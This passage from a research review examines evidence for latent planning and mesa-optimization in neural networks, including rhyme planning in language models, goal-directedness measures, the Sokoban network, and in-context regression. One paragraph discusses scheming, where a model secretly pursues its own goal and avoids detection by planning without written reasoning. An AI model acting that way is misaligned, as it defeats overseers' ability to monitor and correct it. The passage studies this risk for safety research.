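Parameter count is an even worse guide to planning across model families. Maar and colleagues could strongly change the rhyme by intervening at the line break in only two of the models they tested, Gemma-3-27B and the older Gemma-2-9B. Gemma-2-9B therefore seems to have a mechanism that Llama-3.1-70B lacks, although the Llama model has nearly eight times as many parameters.

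In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for Haiku's mechanism in four small models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and did not find it. Adding a word's feature at the line break usually made the next line start with that word but did not change its rhyme. In a typical result, adding the feature for "around" produced "Around the beach he soon found out", which kept the original rhyme. When Jacopin patched all the activity at the line break in Gemma-2-2B, the new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be chance. Jacopin describes the mechanism as "not recovered" rather than refuted, partly because Haiku is probably much larger.

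The strength of the effects in Jacopin's results also varied more than a millionfold depending on the transcoder. The smaller Qwen3 model responded slightly more than the larger one, though both effects were tiny. A trend in planning features could therefore partly reflect how well the transcoders work at each model size. Transcoder quality can't explain all of Hanna and Ameisen's results, because they also measured, without transcoders, how often the models chose the right article or verb.

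None of the models in these experiments uses mixture of experts, so each one's total and active parameter counts are the same, but larger models also differ from smaller ones in serial depth. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, and Gemma-3-27B only begins to rely on the line break around layer 30. But depth can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and does not rely on the line break at all.

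Training also matters when model size is fixed. Hanna and Ameisen compared each Qwen-3 model with its base version, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The larger instruction-tuned models did much better at choosing "is", while the base versions were slightly better at choosing "an". In Maar's rhyming tests, instruction tuning generally raised the planning scores. *LightMTP* (2026) describes training models to predict several upcoming tokens at once. Pushing this further made future tokens easier to read from the model's activity, but eventually made its next-token predictions worse.

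Pretraining may put little pressure on a model to plan backward. The model predicts each token of an existing text from the correct preceding tokens. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it still receives "an" as input for the next prediction, so the mistake doesn't make that prediction harder. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes. If so, a small model with a lot of this training could plan more than a larger one without it.

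### Planning a word and pursuing a goal

Latent planning in these experiments is a weaker notion than planning as Bush and colleagues use the term. It requires a model to represent a future word and prepare for it, but not to compare possible courses of action by their predicted consequences. Haiku had two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", active at once, which hints at a comparison, but nobody has shown that it predicted how each line would turn out before choosing one.

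*Before the Choice* (2026) draws a similar distinction between information about future tokens and information about where a model's unchosen options would have led. Even the second kind can be ambiguous. A model may hold information about several valid routes because it has computed where each leads, or just because it has stored how the places are connected.

Pursuing a goal differs from planning a rhyme, which matters for only one line. A system with a goal would have to keep favouring the same outcome across many situations and find another way to reach it when the usual one failed. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) uses prompts such as a request for a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". The model almost always gets the length exactly right for sentences of up to ten words. It has to prepare for an ending many words away, but the user chose that ending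 and can ask for a different one in the next prompt.

The mechanisms found so far also look fairly specialised. Gemma-2-9B uses different attention heads for rhyming than for answering questions, and Qwen-3 can plan for an article but does little to plan a couplet. The counting mechanism is more general, since the model uses it in several tasks, but tracking the words left is only one part of planning. Together, these results look more like a collection of narrow skills than one general ability.

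Hanna and Ameisen connect their work to scheming, in which a model secretly works towards a goal of its own. People can sometimes catch this by reading a model's written reasoning, but a model that planned well without writing anything down would be harder to catch. They found little complex latent planning in Qwen-3, though the largest model whose circuits they studied had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3. A larger model that planned its words better would not necessarily be more likely to scheme. A model could prepare its rhymes many lines ahead with no goal beyond the poem, and one with a harmful goal could do most of its planning in writing.

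## What internal measure would show that a network is a mesa-optimizer?

A language model that prepares a rhyme several words ahead is planning, but it may have no standard for judging one possible line against another. A mesa-optimizer must have one. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, it searches among options for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. To show that a network fits this definition, researchers would have to find four things inside it:

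- candidate options, such as several possible routes
- a process that compares them
- an objective that ranks them
- an effect of the winning option on what the network does

Even this would not settle every case, because Hubinger and colleagues had no precise general definition of an optimizer and left open how closely search and coherent objectives are related. A large set of heuristics that all served the same harmful goal could be as dangerous as a search.

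"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which a perfect observer would infer from behaviour alone. Every system has a behavioural objective, even a bottle cap, though its objective is only to act like a bottle cap. Behavioural measures are the easiest to apply, but they can only find the behavioural objective.

### Behaviour that fits a goal

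The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which is how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does.

To compute it, researchers pick a utility function, which gives each outcome a value. They then construct a family of model agents that pursue this utility with different degrees of skill and are otherwise as random as possible. The score comes from the model agent m that best predicts the real system:

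MEG = max over m of E[ sum over decisions of (log m(choice) − log(1/n)) ]

Here m(choice) is the probability that the model agent assigns to the system's actual choice, n is the number of options at that decision, and E is the average over the situations the system encounters. For a single decision, the model agent picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where a higher β means a more skilful agent.

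Suppose a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. The best model agent also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the average log probability it gives to the mouse's choices is −0.50. A coin toss gives −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure counts consistent avoidance as equally goal-directed.

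If researchers don't know the goal, they can search for the utility function that gives the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on an agent crossing a small grid beside a cliff. As they enlarged the goal area, the agent's score for the true reward fell, because more policies would have done well. Its score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as it would if only those were rewarded. A high score therefore doesn't mean researchers have found the goal that training rewarded.

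The more basic problem is that MEG depends only on a system's behaviour. A network that looks up a memorised route gets the same score as one that behaves the same way but finds the route by search. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze with red doors, "reach a door" and "reach something red" also predict the agent's behaviour equally well until the doors change colour.

The measure also does not always distinguish a means from an end. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent can affect an outcome only through some intermediate step, it will seem at least as goal-directed towards the step as towards the outcome. The result depends on the choice of variables too, since any system that always does the same thing in the same situation scores as maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge these limits and hope to apply the measure to a network's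 internal activity as well.

A system with a goal may also fail to reach it because it has misread its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to allow for this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grid mazes to a goal square, and trained a probe to reconstruct the model's internal map of each maze. On average, about 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were sensible on the reconstructed map.

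This suggests that many errors came from a poor map rather than a weak goal. A comparison with maps that have random errors would make the evidence more convincing, since moving the goal by a square or two can make a mistake look sensible by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real maze slightly better overall than the reconstructed one.

Arghal and colleagues also put a useless key in some mazes. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys bring progress. The model behaves as if it had a weak preference for the key, but this behaviour doesn't show whether the key is part of an objective or just triggers a heuristic.

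### Extra computation and readable plans

A search can examine more options if it runs for longer, so a network that improves with extra computation may be searching. The DRC, the recurrent network that plays Sokoban, does improve, but it might only need the time to pass information across the board. A lack of improvement is only weak evidence against search. The chess network Leela can't use more time because it chooses its move in a fixed number of layers, and a search that has already finished gains nothing from continuing.

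Probes come closer to measuring the plan itself, because they can show that a network's activity contains information about its future actions. But an example from Hanna and Ameisen shows that this information is not enough to establish planning. When a model that always counts up from 0 in even numbers has just written 4, a probe can learn to predict 6, 8 and 10 from the activity that represents the 4, even if the model doesn't represent those later numbers. Similarly, a probe could predict the next ten turns of an animal following a habitual route.

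A powerful probe may also compute the plan itself. Arghal and colleagues reduced this problem by making their probe predict ten of GPT-OSS-20B's moves at once, so it could not use its prediction of one move to improve the next. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the best probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time and the first five all right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get 25% and 0.1%, but in a maze, a probe that detected only the rough direction of the goal would do much better than that. After the model had reasoned, the probe predicted the first move better (66.5%) but long sequences worse.

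Probes also pick up activity that the network doesn't use. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the DRC's actions in two ways: by editing with probes, and by editing its path channels, the grids of activation that hold its future moves. For the player's movements, editing with probes worked 21% of the time and editing the channels worked 53% of the time. For box movements, the rates were close (83% and 86%). The researchers think some of the probes' weight was on channels that only correlate with the plan.

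### Changing the plan

Causal interventions can show whether a network uses the information that a probe finds. When Arghal and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS-20B's activity with activity from mazes where the player or the goal was somewhere else, the model changed its choices only if they replaced the activity in every layer at once. Replacing it in single layers at the positions they had probed had no effect. They therefore consider it an open question whether the model's internal map affects its behaviour.

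A network may even represent how good each action is without reliably choosing the better ones. Luo and Pan (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, call this value-policy dissociation. They found it in language model agents that had to choose actions with consequences several steps later. When Luo and Pan used these represented values to adjust the agents' internal activity during the task, the results improved.

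An intervention can also change a network's behaviour without acting on a plan. Four of the DRC's channels only pass the next move to the output. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the next action in 99.7% of tests by editing these channels, a higher rate than they got with any of the channels that hold the plan. A large effect on behaviour is therefore not by itself a sign of planning, because edits work best right before the network acts.

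Bush and colleagues used a stricter criterion. The network had to finish the level by the longer route, so the new plan had to hold up over many moves. A network that recalled a stored route and followed it would still pass this kind of test, since changing the stored route would change where it went. Interventions can show that a plan affects action, but researchers need other evidence that the network made the plan by comparing options.

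### Recovering the algorithm

The best evidence of comparison is an account of how the weights produce the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues list four parts of a search algorithm and say that parts of the DRC correspond to each:

- a representation of states
- a model of which states each action leads to
- a rule for which options to explore further
- a value that decides between the finished plans

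An explanation based on a network's weights should hold for every input, while an intervention covers only the cases that researchers test. For example, the weights that extend routes should extend them on any board.

The explanation can still be incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the DRC's 96 channels. They also found that slightly changing an obstacle or moving the player by one square sometimes changed the network's plan for no good reason. Hidden heuristics could therefore produce some of the decisions that seem to come from the search.

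It is also hard to check that a recovered mechanism is the right one. Researchers usually isolate the proposed part of the network by replacing the signals from everything else, then see whether it still produces the same behaviour. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that this test sometimes gave the worse of two equal-sized mechanisms the higher score. Replacing the other signals changes the part's normal conditions, so a mechanism can score well because it suits the altered ones. Researchers who want to claim that a network searches should also test their account on the intact network, as Taufeeque and colleagues did when they made the DRC plan a route through a wall.

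### Swapping the objective

The most direct test for a mesa-optimizer would be to find its objective, replace it, and see whether the same search now works toward the new goal. In the maze with red doors, researchers would look for whatever makes the network rank red things highly and replace it with something that ranks blue things highly. A mesa-optimizer should then reach blue things, even when that requires a route it has never taken. A set of heuristics should do badly, because part of the old goal is built into each heuristic.

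The closest result is in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). They studied a network that moves through mazes containing a piece of cheese, and found 11 channels that track the cheese's location. They could steer which goal the network pursued by changing a single activation.

This edit controls the network's behaviour but may not change its objective. If the edit makes the network represent the cheese in a different place, it changes something like a belief, and the network could still be following the heuristic "go towards the cheese". Mini and colleagues also found that the network pursued several goals depending on the context and represented them redundantly in many of its parts, so such a network may have no single objective to replace.

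A successful swap therefore needs two controls. Researchers should add an obstacle after making the change, to check that the network finds a way round it instead of just drifting in a new direction. They should also change what the network seeks, not only its representation of where the target is. A network that passed would very likely have a search with a separate objective. Failure would be weaker evidence against this, because the objective and the search could be too entangled to change one without damaging the other.

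In language models, *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests where an objective might be. It investigates whether some neurons predict a model's chance of success partway through a problem:

V(s) = E[final reward | the text so far, s]

where the final reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Such neurons would be useful, but a forecast of success is not yet an objective. A model could predict that an answer will be wrong and carry on writing it. To count as part of a mesa-optimizer, the forecast would have to differ between the model's options and influence which one it picks, and Luo and Pan's results suggest that the second condition often fails.

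### Transformers that learn by regression

Two teams have claimed to find mesa-optimizers in trained networks. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues made the earlier claim in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), about networks that predict the next item in a sequence. In their simplest task, each item is a list of numbers, and a hidden rule turns each item into the next. The rule differs between sequences, so the network has to work it out from the earlier items.

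A version with single numbers shows the idea. Suppose the sequence is 1, 2, 4 and each number is Φ times the previous one. Von Oswald and colleagues proposed that the network looks for the Φ with the smallest total error on the pairs so far:

L(Φ) = ½(2 − Φ × 1)² + ½(4 − Φ × 2)²

It could do this by gradient descent, starting from Φ = 0 and repeatedly taking a step that reduces L. The slope of L at 0 is −10. With a step size of 0.1, Φ becomes 1, and the network predicts 1 × 4 = 4 as the next number. A second step gives Φ = 1.5 and a prediction of 6, and a third gives Φ = 1.75 and a prediction of 7. The predictions approach the right answer, 8. The network's weights don't change during these steps, because Φ exists only in its activations.

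Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one layer of a simplified transformer can carry out one step of gradient descent. They then trained a one-layer network to predict sequences, and it learned to do almost exactly that. Standard transformers with three and seven layers improved with longer sequences at nearly the same rate as three and seven steps of a more refined version of the method. The researchers had tuned that version to predict well rather than to imitate the transformers, which makes the match more convincing. Probes also decoded the next item more accurately from later layers, as one would expect if each layer improved the prediction.

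It is less clear that the one-layer network searches. Starting from Φ = 0, a single step of gradient descent gives the same prediction as a simple sum:

0.1 × (2 × 1 × 4 + 4 × 2 × 4) = 4

The network weights each number that followed an earlier one by how well the earlier number matches the current one, then adds up the results. It doesn't compare candidates, and the calculation doesn't include the error L. Deeper networks are better examples because they improve an answer over several steps, but even in them the objective is reflected only in the direction of each step.

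Critics have asked whether anything similar happens in ordinary language models, which can also learn a task from examples in a prompt. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected that earlier researchers, including von Oswald's team, had either chosen the weights by hand or trained networks directly on the kind of task they later tested. Parts of the hand-chosen weights were also nearly all zero, unlike the weights of the language model LLaMa-7B.

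Shen and colleagues' experiments on LLaMa-7B support the same conclusion. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference, but changing the order of the examples in the prompt changed the model's answers. In-context learning and gradient descent also changed the model's predictions in different ways.

These objections apply only partly to *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, whose networks learned by predicting the next item, as language models do, but from artificial and very regular data. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) studied a one-layer network mathematically and found a condition on the data under which gradient descent emerges. When the condition fails, the trained network generally does something else. Shen and colleagues' results show that a finding from a small regression network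 can't be assumed to hold for a large language model. They don't rule out internal optimization in language models, which could use a different method that depends on the order of the examples.

For safety, the more important limit is the kind of objective these networks have. They minimise prediction error within one sequence and do not act on the world. Taufeeque and colleagues make this objection and say the DRC is a better example because it is an agent.

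### Does the DRC have an objective?

Taufeeque and colleagues base their claim on the DRC's planning process and what they call its learned value function. Activations in the path channels behave somewhat like estimates of how good each move is, since positive activation spreads from targets and negative activation spreads from obstacles.

These values don't match the training reward. The DRC lost 0.1 points for every step in training, so a route that takes six more steps should be worth 0.6 points less. The path channels contain no such penalty. The network usually picks the shorter route, but only because it connects sooner. It picked the longer of two routes when both had two squares left to complete, but the shorter one when the longer had three left.

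If the path channels hold the DRC's mesa-objective, that objective therefore differs from the base objective, though harmlessly, and also from the behavioural objective. Someone who watched the network on ordinary levels would see it choose short routes and conclude that its objective is to save steps. But its preference for short routes comes from the speed of the search, not from anything the search uses to rank routes.

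But the same finding is a reason to doubt that the DRC represents an objective at all. If its dynamics can produce a preference for short routes without representing length, they may produce other preferences in the same way. No one has found a number inside the network that scores a whole route. The winner-takes-all mechanism only compares directions at a single square, and it slightly favours some directions over others. Researchers have not yet explained what determines which box the network moves first.

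The DRC has an output, called a critic, that estimates future reward, which programmers added to help with training. The network calculates this estimate alongside its choice of move and doesn't use it to make that choice, so the estimate can't be the objective that ranks the options.

The DRC explicitly represents where the targets are. Eight of its channels mostly mark targets, boxes or the player, and it extends routes backwards from the targets. Its standard for choosing among those routes seems to be only implicit. The DRC is therefore a mesa-optimizer on a loose reading of Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but probably not on a strict reading, which requires an explicit function that scores the options.

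Trying to make the DRC treat another feature of the board as the target, by changing only the weights that mark targets, could help show whether its search is separate from its goal. If it then pushed boxes to that feature as skilfully as before, the two would be separate. If every weight that starts or stops a route needed its own adjustment, the goal would be spread through the search. Simply moving a target would prove little, since the DRC already handles targets in new places on every level.

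### How the evidence compares

Every system in the table behaves in ways that some goal predicts well, at least on its own tasks, so the table leaves out behaviour. A dash means there is no clear result.

| System | Gains from extra computation | Future choices readable | Editing changes behaviour | Algorithm recovered | Objective found or swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC, Sokoban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly, for routes | Goal squares found |
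| Leela, chess | Has a fixed number of layers | Yes | Yes | In part | — |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, rhymes | — | Yes | Yes | In part | — |
| Qwen-3 14B, "a" or "an" | — | Yes | Yes | In part | — |
| GPT-OSS-20B, mazes | — | A few moves | Only with every layer | — | — |
| Maze network, cheese | — | Cheese location | Yes | — | Perhaps only its location |
| Regression transformers | Deeper ones predict better | Yes | — | Almost fully, for one layer | Implied by each step |

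The last column has the fewest entries, although it matters most for deciding whether a network is a mesa-optimizer. Parameter count doesn't predict which systems have the best evidence. The two systems whose algorithms researchers have worked out most completely are among the smallest, largely because small networks are easier to analyze.

### Turning the evidence into numbers

To compare networks of different sizes, researchers would need a numerical measure, not just a yes-or-no test. One could be planning distance, the greatest number of steps ahead at which changing a represented future action still changes the network's current action. It should be measured by intervention, because a network's activations can predict actions much further ahead than the network plans. For example, the DRC's long-term channels predict moves 10 to 50 steps ahead, but changing a represented move 50 steps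 away may not affect the next one. Measured by intervention, Qwen-3's planning distance when choosing between "a" and "an" is one word.

Another number could be the share of behaviour that depends on the plan:

plan dependence = loss of success when the plan is erased − loss when the same amount of other activity is erased

Taufeeque and colleagues have already measured both parts for the DRC. Clearing 37 path channels cut its success by 41.3%, and clearing the 37 non-path channels cut it by 10.5%, so its plan dependence is about 31 percentage points. This is a lower limit because they cleared only 37 of the DRC's 59 path channels.

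Hanna and Ameisen calculated a similar measure for Qwen-3: the proportion of influence on the next word that runs through planning features. The proportion was higher when a model correctly wrote "an" than when it chose the wrong article, but it was never large. Much of the remaining influence probably came from features that call for an article of either kind. A plan can therefore determine which of two options the model chooses while accounting for little of the total influence. A good measure would count only the influence that favours one option over the other.

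A third number could be gain per unit of compute. For the DRC, this would be the rise in success from extra steps before the first move, divided by the number of extra layer runs. Researchers could test how much of the gain comes from planning by giving the network the same extra steps while holding its path channels fixed. Any gain that remained would come from something other than planning.

None of these numbers measures whether a network has a separate objective. Measuring that would require a retargeting rate, the share of new situations in which the network reaches a substituted goal as efficiently as it used to reach the old one. Averaging the four measures into one score would be a mistake, because a network could get a high average by planning far ahead and depending heavily on its plans, even if it had no separate objective.

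Measuring many networks this way would take a lot of work, and AI agents may be able to do some of it. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of agents the Sokoban network and Bush and colleagues' question, but not their answers. The agents recovered an average of 76% of the main findings. The original paper may have been in the training data of the agents' language models, although other systems built on some of the same models recovered only 6–19%.

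The agents did best at finding information with probes and worse at causal interventions and at explaining how the plans form. For example, they did not discover that the network plans from both ends of a route. If this pattern holds, automated research will produce plenty of evidence that networks contain information about their future actions, but much less evidence about whether networks compare options or have an objective.

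## How could the link between training pressure and planning be tested?

Hubinger and colleagues predict that a network will do more searching of its own if its training covers more kinds of situation. In their toy model, training has P bits of optimization for N situations and picks the amount of learned search, x, that maximizes the total for each situation, (P − f(x)) / N + x. They leave open how fast the cost of search, f(x), grows. Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x², so that each extra bit of search costs more than the last. The best x is then N/2, for as long as training has enough bits to pay for it:

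| Situations (N) | Bits of search (x) | Bits of tuning per situation | Total | Share from search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 5% |
| 20 | 10 | 45 | 55 | 18% |
| 50 | 25 | 7.5 | 32.5 | 77% |
| 100 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 100% |

With 100 situations, x would ideally be 50, but that would cost 2,500 bits. Training therefore spends all 1,000 on search and gets 31.6.

The steady rise comes from the choice of x². If every bit of search required 30 bits of training, the model would predict no search below 30 situations and only search above 30. Either a slow rise or a sudden jump would therefore fit the proposed link, but search that stayed flat or fell as situations multiplied would not.

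The formula does not include parameter count. Hubinger and colleagues say only that x must have a maximum, because a learned algorithm has limited computing power. That maximum might be lower for a small network. A limit of 10 bits would change nothing with 10 situations, but with 50 the share from search would drop from 77% to 36%. On this account, size matters for search mainly when the environment is diverse.

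Several of the model's assumptions could fail in a real network. One is that each situation needs a completely different policy, but 10,000 Sokoban levels from one generator have a lot in common, so N may be much smaller than the number of levels. Two other assumptions are that search is equally hard to learn however many situations there are, and that training finds the best mixture of search and tuning.

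Some writers already treat the prediction as established. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems, lists diverse environments among three pressures that make mesa-optimization likely in capable systems. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says only that search can be an advantage when inputs vary widely. The answer matters in practice because Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers might avoid mesa-optimizers by training many narrow AI services instead of one general system. If diversity has little effect on search, developers who did this would lose a lot of usefulness without making mesa-optimizers much less likely.

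### Sokoban with fewer levels

The nearest existing test comes from the original work on the DRC, the recurrent network that learned to play Sokoban. Guez and colleagues trained a larger version, DRC(3,3), and a smaller one, DRC(1,1), on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels. They then measured the generalization gap, the percentage of training levels a network solves minus the percentage of new levels it solves. A network that has only memorized its training levels will have a large gap.

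With 10,000 levels, the gap was 6.5 percentage points for the larger network and 33.5 for the smaller. Guez and colleagues also tested both networks, which had trained with four boxes, on levels with seven. The larger network's success rate fell by 3.5% and the smaller one's by 18.5%. The results were similar in Boxworld, a game in which the player has to open coloured locks in the right order with keys that work only once.

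One would expect the opposite if extra parameters mostly helped a network memorise. But the comparison can't show that parameters were responsible, because the larger network also does about three times as much computation. The difference in parameters also depends on which ones are counted. DRC(3,3) has only 17% more in total but three times as many in its recurrent layers, which hold less than half of the total. Guez and colleagues had another version, DRC(1,9), which adds computation without adding parameters. Training it on the smaller sets of levels would have helped separate the two effects, but they did not do so.

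They also measured success rather than plans, and good heuristics can carry over to new levels too. To find harder levels, they trained a DRC(1,1) whose memory they wiped after every move, and kept the levels it failed. This network had very little room to search but still solved about 95% of ordinary levels, so a high score on ordinary levels is weak evidence of planning.

Networks trained on only 1,000 levels did worse even on those levels, probably because a large set includes easy levels from which a network can learn to solve harder ones. A network that never solves a level has no solutions to memorise and no training pressure to plan. Guez and colleagues avoided this problem by training the same networks to imitate an expert player. The larger and smaller networks then made similar numbers of errors on small training sets, but the larger one still did better on new levels.

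### Memorising or learning a general method

The most closely controlled study of diversity examined the inside of the networks, though it did not study planning. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol in a sequence. Each sequence followed one of K hidden rules, and each rule set how likely every symbol was to follow every other. Under one rule, for example, a 3 might usually be followed by a 7.

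A network can do this task in two ways. It can memorise all K rules, identify which one the sequence follows and apply it. Or it can find the earlier 3s in the sequence and check what came after them, which works for any rule. The two methods need different patterns of attention, so Gibson and colleagues could tell from a network's activity which one it was using.

Networks memorised when there were fewer than about 94 rules and learned the general method when there were more. At 94 rules, Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. Some learned the general method early, others had not learned it after 50,000 training steps, and hardly any fell in between. An average would describe almost none of these networks, and a researcher who trained only two or three could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

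The threshold depended on how quickly the network learned each method, so it was not a fixed property of the task. When Gibson and colleagues slowed learning in one part of the general method, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by telling the network which rule it was seeing, the threshold rose about tenfold. They conclude that the two methods compete during training, and that the network tends to end up using the one that starts to work first. This is a problem for the toy model, in which training always picks the best mixture.

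The length of training matters as well. With between 94 and roughly 7,000 rules, the networks first learned the general method, then drifted back to memorising. Above 7,000, Gibson and colleagues expect the general method to last, apparently because the network has no room to store so many rules. If so, a larger network could go on memorising with more rules, and extra parameters would favour memorising over the general method. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found a similar drift in transformers that learn regression tasks. They kept moving closer to the memorised solution even with more tasks than Raventós and colleagues had claimed were enough to stop this.

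The toy model has a version of this effect. P grows with the number of training steps. With 50 situations and ten times as many bits, x is still 25, but its share of the total falls from 77% to 12%. Two laboratories that trained identical networks for different lengths of time could therefore disagree about how much diversity a general method needs.

The effect of diversity can also be confused with the effect of more data. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) avoided this by keeping the number of training prompts at 1.2 million while raising the number of tasks from 24 to 192. More tasks improved results on new tasks for both kinds of learner. However, one of them, a kernel learner, which can't learn new features of the data, became less accurate on its training tasks.

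The general method in Gibson's networks is a kind of counting. It doesn't compare possible futures, so it is a heuristic by the definitions used for Sokoban. This is probably the weakest point in the argument that diverse training leads to planning, because varied training favours methods that work in many situations, and search is only one of them. To test the link, researchers need to use tasks that no simple general rule can solve and check what the network learned instead.

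### Why size is the wrong outcome to measure

Biologists often test ideas about intelligence by asking which conditions go with large brains. Researchers can likewise ask which conditions produce large artificial networks. Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025), in *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, did this with simulated animals that looked for food on a 20-by-20 grid. Colour showed whether food was edible or poisonous, and the colours changed with the seasons. Each animal lived through one to four seasons in 100 steps.

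The animals' networks evolved over 400 generations. In each generation, 150 animals learned by reinforcement learning, and the best 15 then became parents. The offspring inherited their parents' network layout and starting weights, but nothing their parents had learned. Mutations could add or remove connections, so networks could grow or shrink. Heesom-Green and colleagues repeated this 20 times for each number of seasons.

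When larger networks used no extra energy, the number of seasons had no significant effect on network size. When larger networks used more energy, more seasons led to smaller networks, with a rank correlation of −0.43. This is the opposite of what the cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts, which is that large brains evolved to help animals cope with change. Heesom-Green and colleagues think the result fits the expensive brain hypothesis, in which an animal can sustain a larger brain only if it takes in more energy or uses less on other organs. Animals that experienced more seasons found less food, and a statistical analysis suggested that this explained their smaller networks.

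That explanation has a weakness, because these animals could not starve and energy only affected their score. Doubling a network from its starting size took off one point, as much as one item of food was worth, however much the animal had eaten. A simpler explanation may be that extra connections helped less when the colours kept changing. The networks also had no memory from one step to the next, which may have made it hard for a larger one to keep track of the season.

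Either way, the study gives a reason not to use size as the outcome. The same change in the environment had no clear effect on size in one version and reduced it in the other, and the versions differed only in the penalty for each connection. Networks penalized for their size were smaller but found about as much food. Someone who saw only the sizes might conclude that seasons make animals less able to cope with change, or that seasons have no effect. Neither conclusion would be evidence about planning, which the study did not measure.

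### When planning pays

Training can favour planning only where planning helps. Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026), in *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It*, looked for such conditions with programs they wrote by hand. Each day, a program had to get a simulated animal from home to food on a grid with barriers, some of which moved overnight. One program remembered what it had seen, built a map and planned a route. Another mostly used a sense like smell to pick moves that led closer to the food, and sometimes wandered at random.

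On a 15-by-15 grid, the planner averaged 80 steps a day, the smell-follower 200, and a program with a perfect map 15.5. The planner's advantage grew with the distance to the food and the number of barriers, and on large grids it was more than thirtyfold if the animal always knew where it was. When the animal sometimes slipped and lost track of its position, the advantage shrank, and with enough slips the smell-follower did better. Mugan and MacIver's simulated prey also gained from planning only in some habitats, so pressure towards planning may often peak in the middle of a range of conditions.

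Madani and colleagues also tried a network trained by reinforcement learning. On an empty grid it eventually learned a good path. With barriers on only 10% of the squares, its training became unstable, and some days took it tens of thousands of steps. This was a brief trial of one method, with very little training by the usual standards. Still, it illustrates that training can fail to produce planning even in an environment that heavily rewards it.

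Language models provide looser evidence. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one of four text-based environments and tested it in the others. Scores in the other environments usually fell, and the researchers investigated what limited the drop. They measured planning complexity as the average number of steps the model took before this training, counting each failure as 50 steps.

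| Training environment | Planning complexity | Characters in a typical description | Rank for performance elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld (laboratory tasks) | 43.5 | 2,851 | 1st |
| Sokoban | 44.0 | 3,114 | 2nd |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 33.9 | 3,063 | 3rd |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 42.0 | 1,572 | 4th |

Liu and colleagues conclude that both planning complexity and the amount of information in each description help a model keep its abilities elsewhere. The case for planning complexity is weak. ALFWorld scores almost as high on it as the top two environments but came last, and the measure does not separate tasks that need a long plan from tasks that are hard for some other reason. Liu and colleagues tested the amount of information by adding irrelevant text to the descriptions, and scores in the other environments rose by 6% to 43%. They did not vary planning complexity,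 because it is hard to change without changing the task, and they call the evidence from the four environments "indicative rather than conclusive". They also did not check whether any of the models planned internally.

### A possible experiment

The methods for a better test mostly exist. Bush and colleagues followed a Sokoban network's plans through training, and they name the effects of architecture and environment as questions for future work. Sokoban is a good place to start, because researchers already know what plans look like there and can change the game in several ways:

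- **Diversity:** train on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 or 900,000 levels, with the same total number of training steps.
- **Irreversibility:** use the normal rules, or let the player pull boxes as well as push them, so that most mistakes can be undone.
- **Hidden information:** show the whole board, or only the squares near the player along with a record of those it has already seen.
- **Need for planning:** use levels that a short program of fixed rules can solve, or levels of the same size and solution length that defeat the program.

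The last of these is the most important control. If a rule such as "push the nearest box to the nearest target" solves every level, a network does not need to search, even when it trains on 900,000 levels. Planning should increase with diversity among the levels the program cannot solve, and much less, if at all, among the others.

The networks need to vary too, in a way that separates parameters from serial depth and computation. Four versions of a one-layer recurrent network would do this:

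| Version | Parameters in the layer | Serial depth per move | Layer runs per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1× | 8 | 8 |
| More runs in sequence | 1× | 24 | 24 |
| Three copies side by side, with shared weights | 1× | 8 | 24 |
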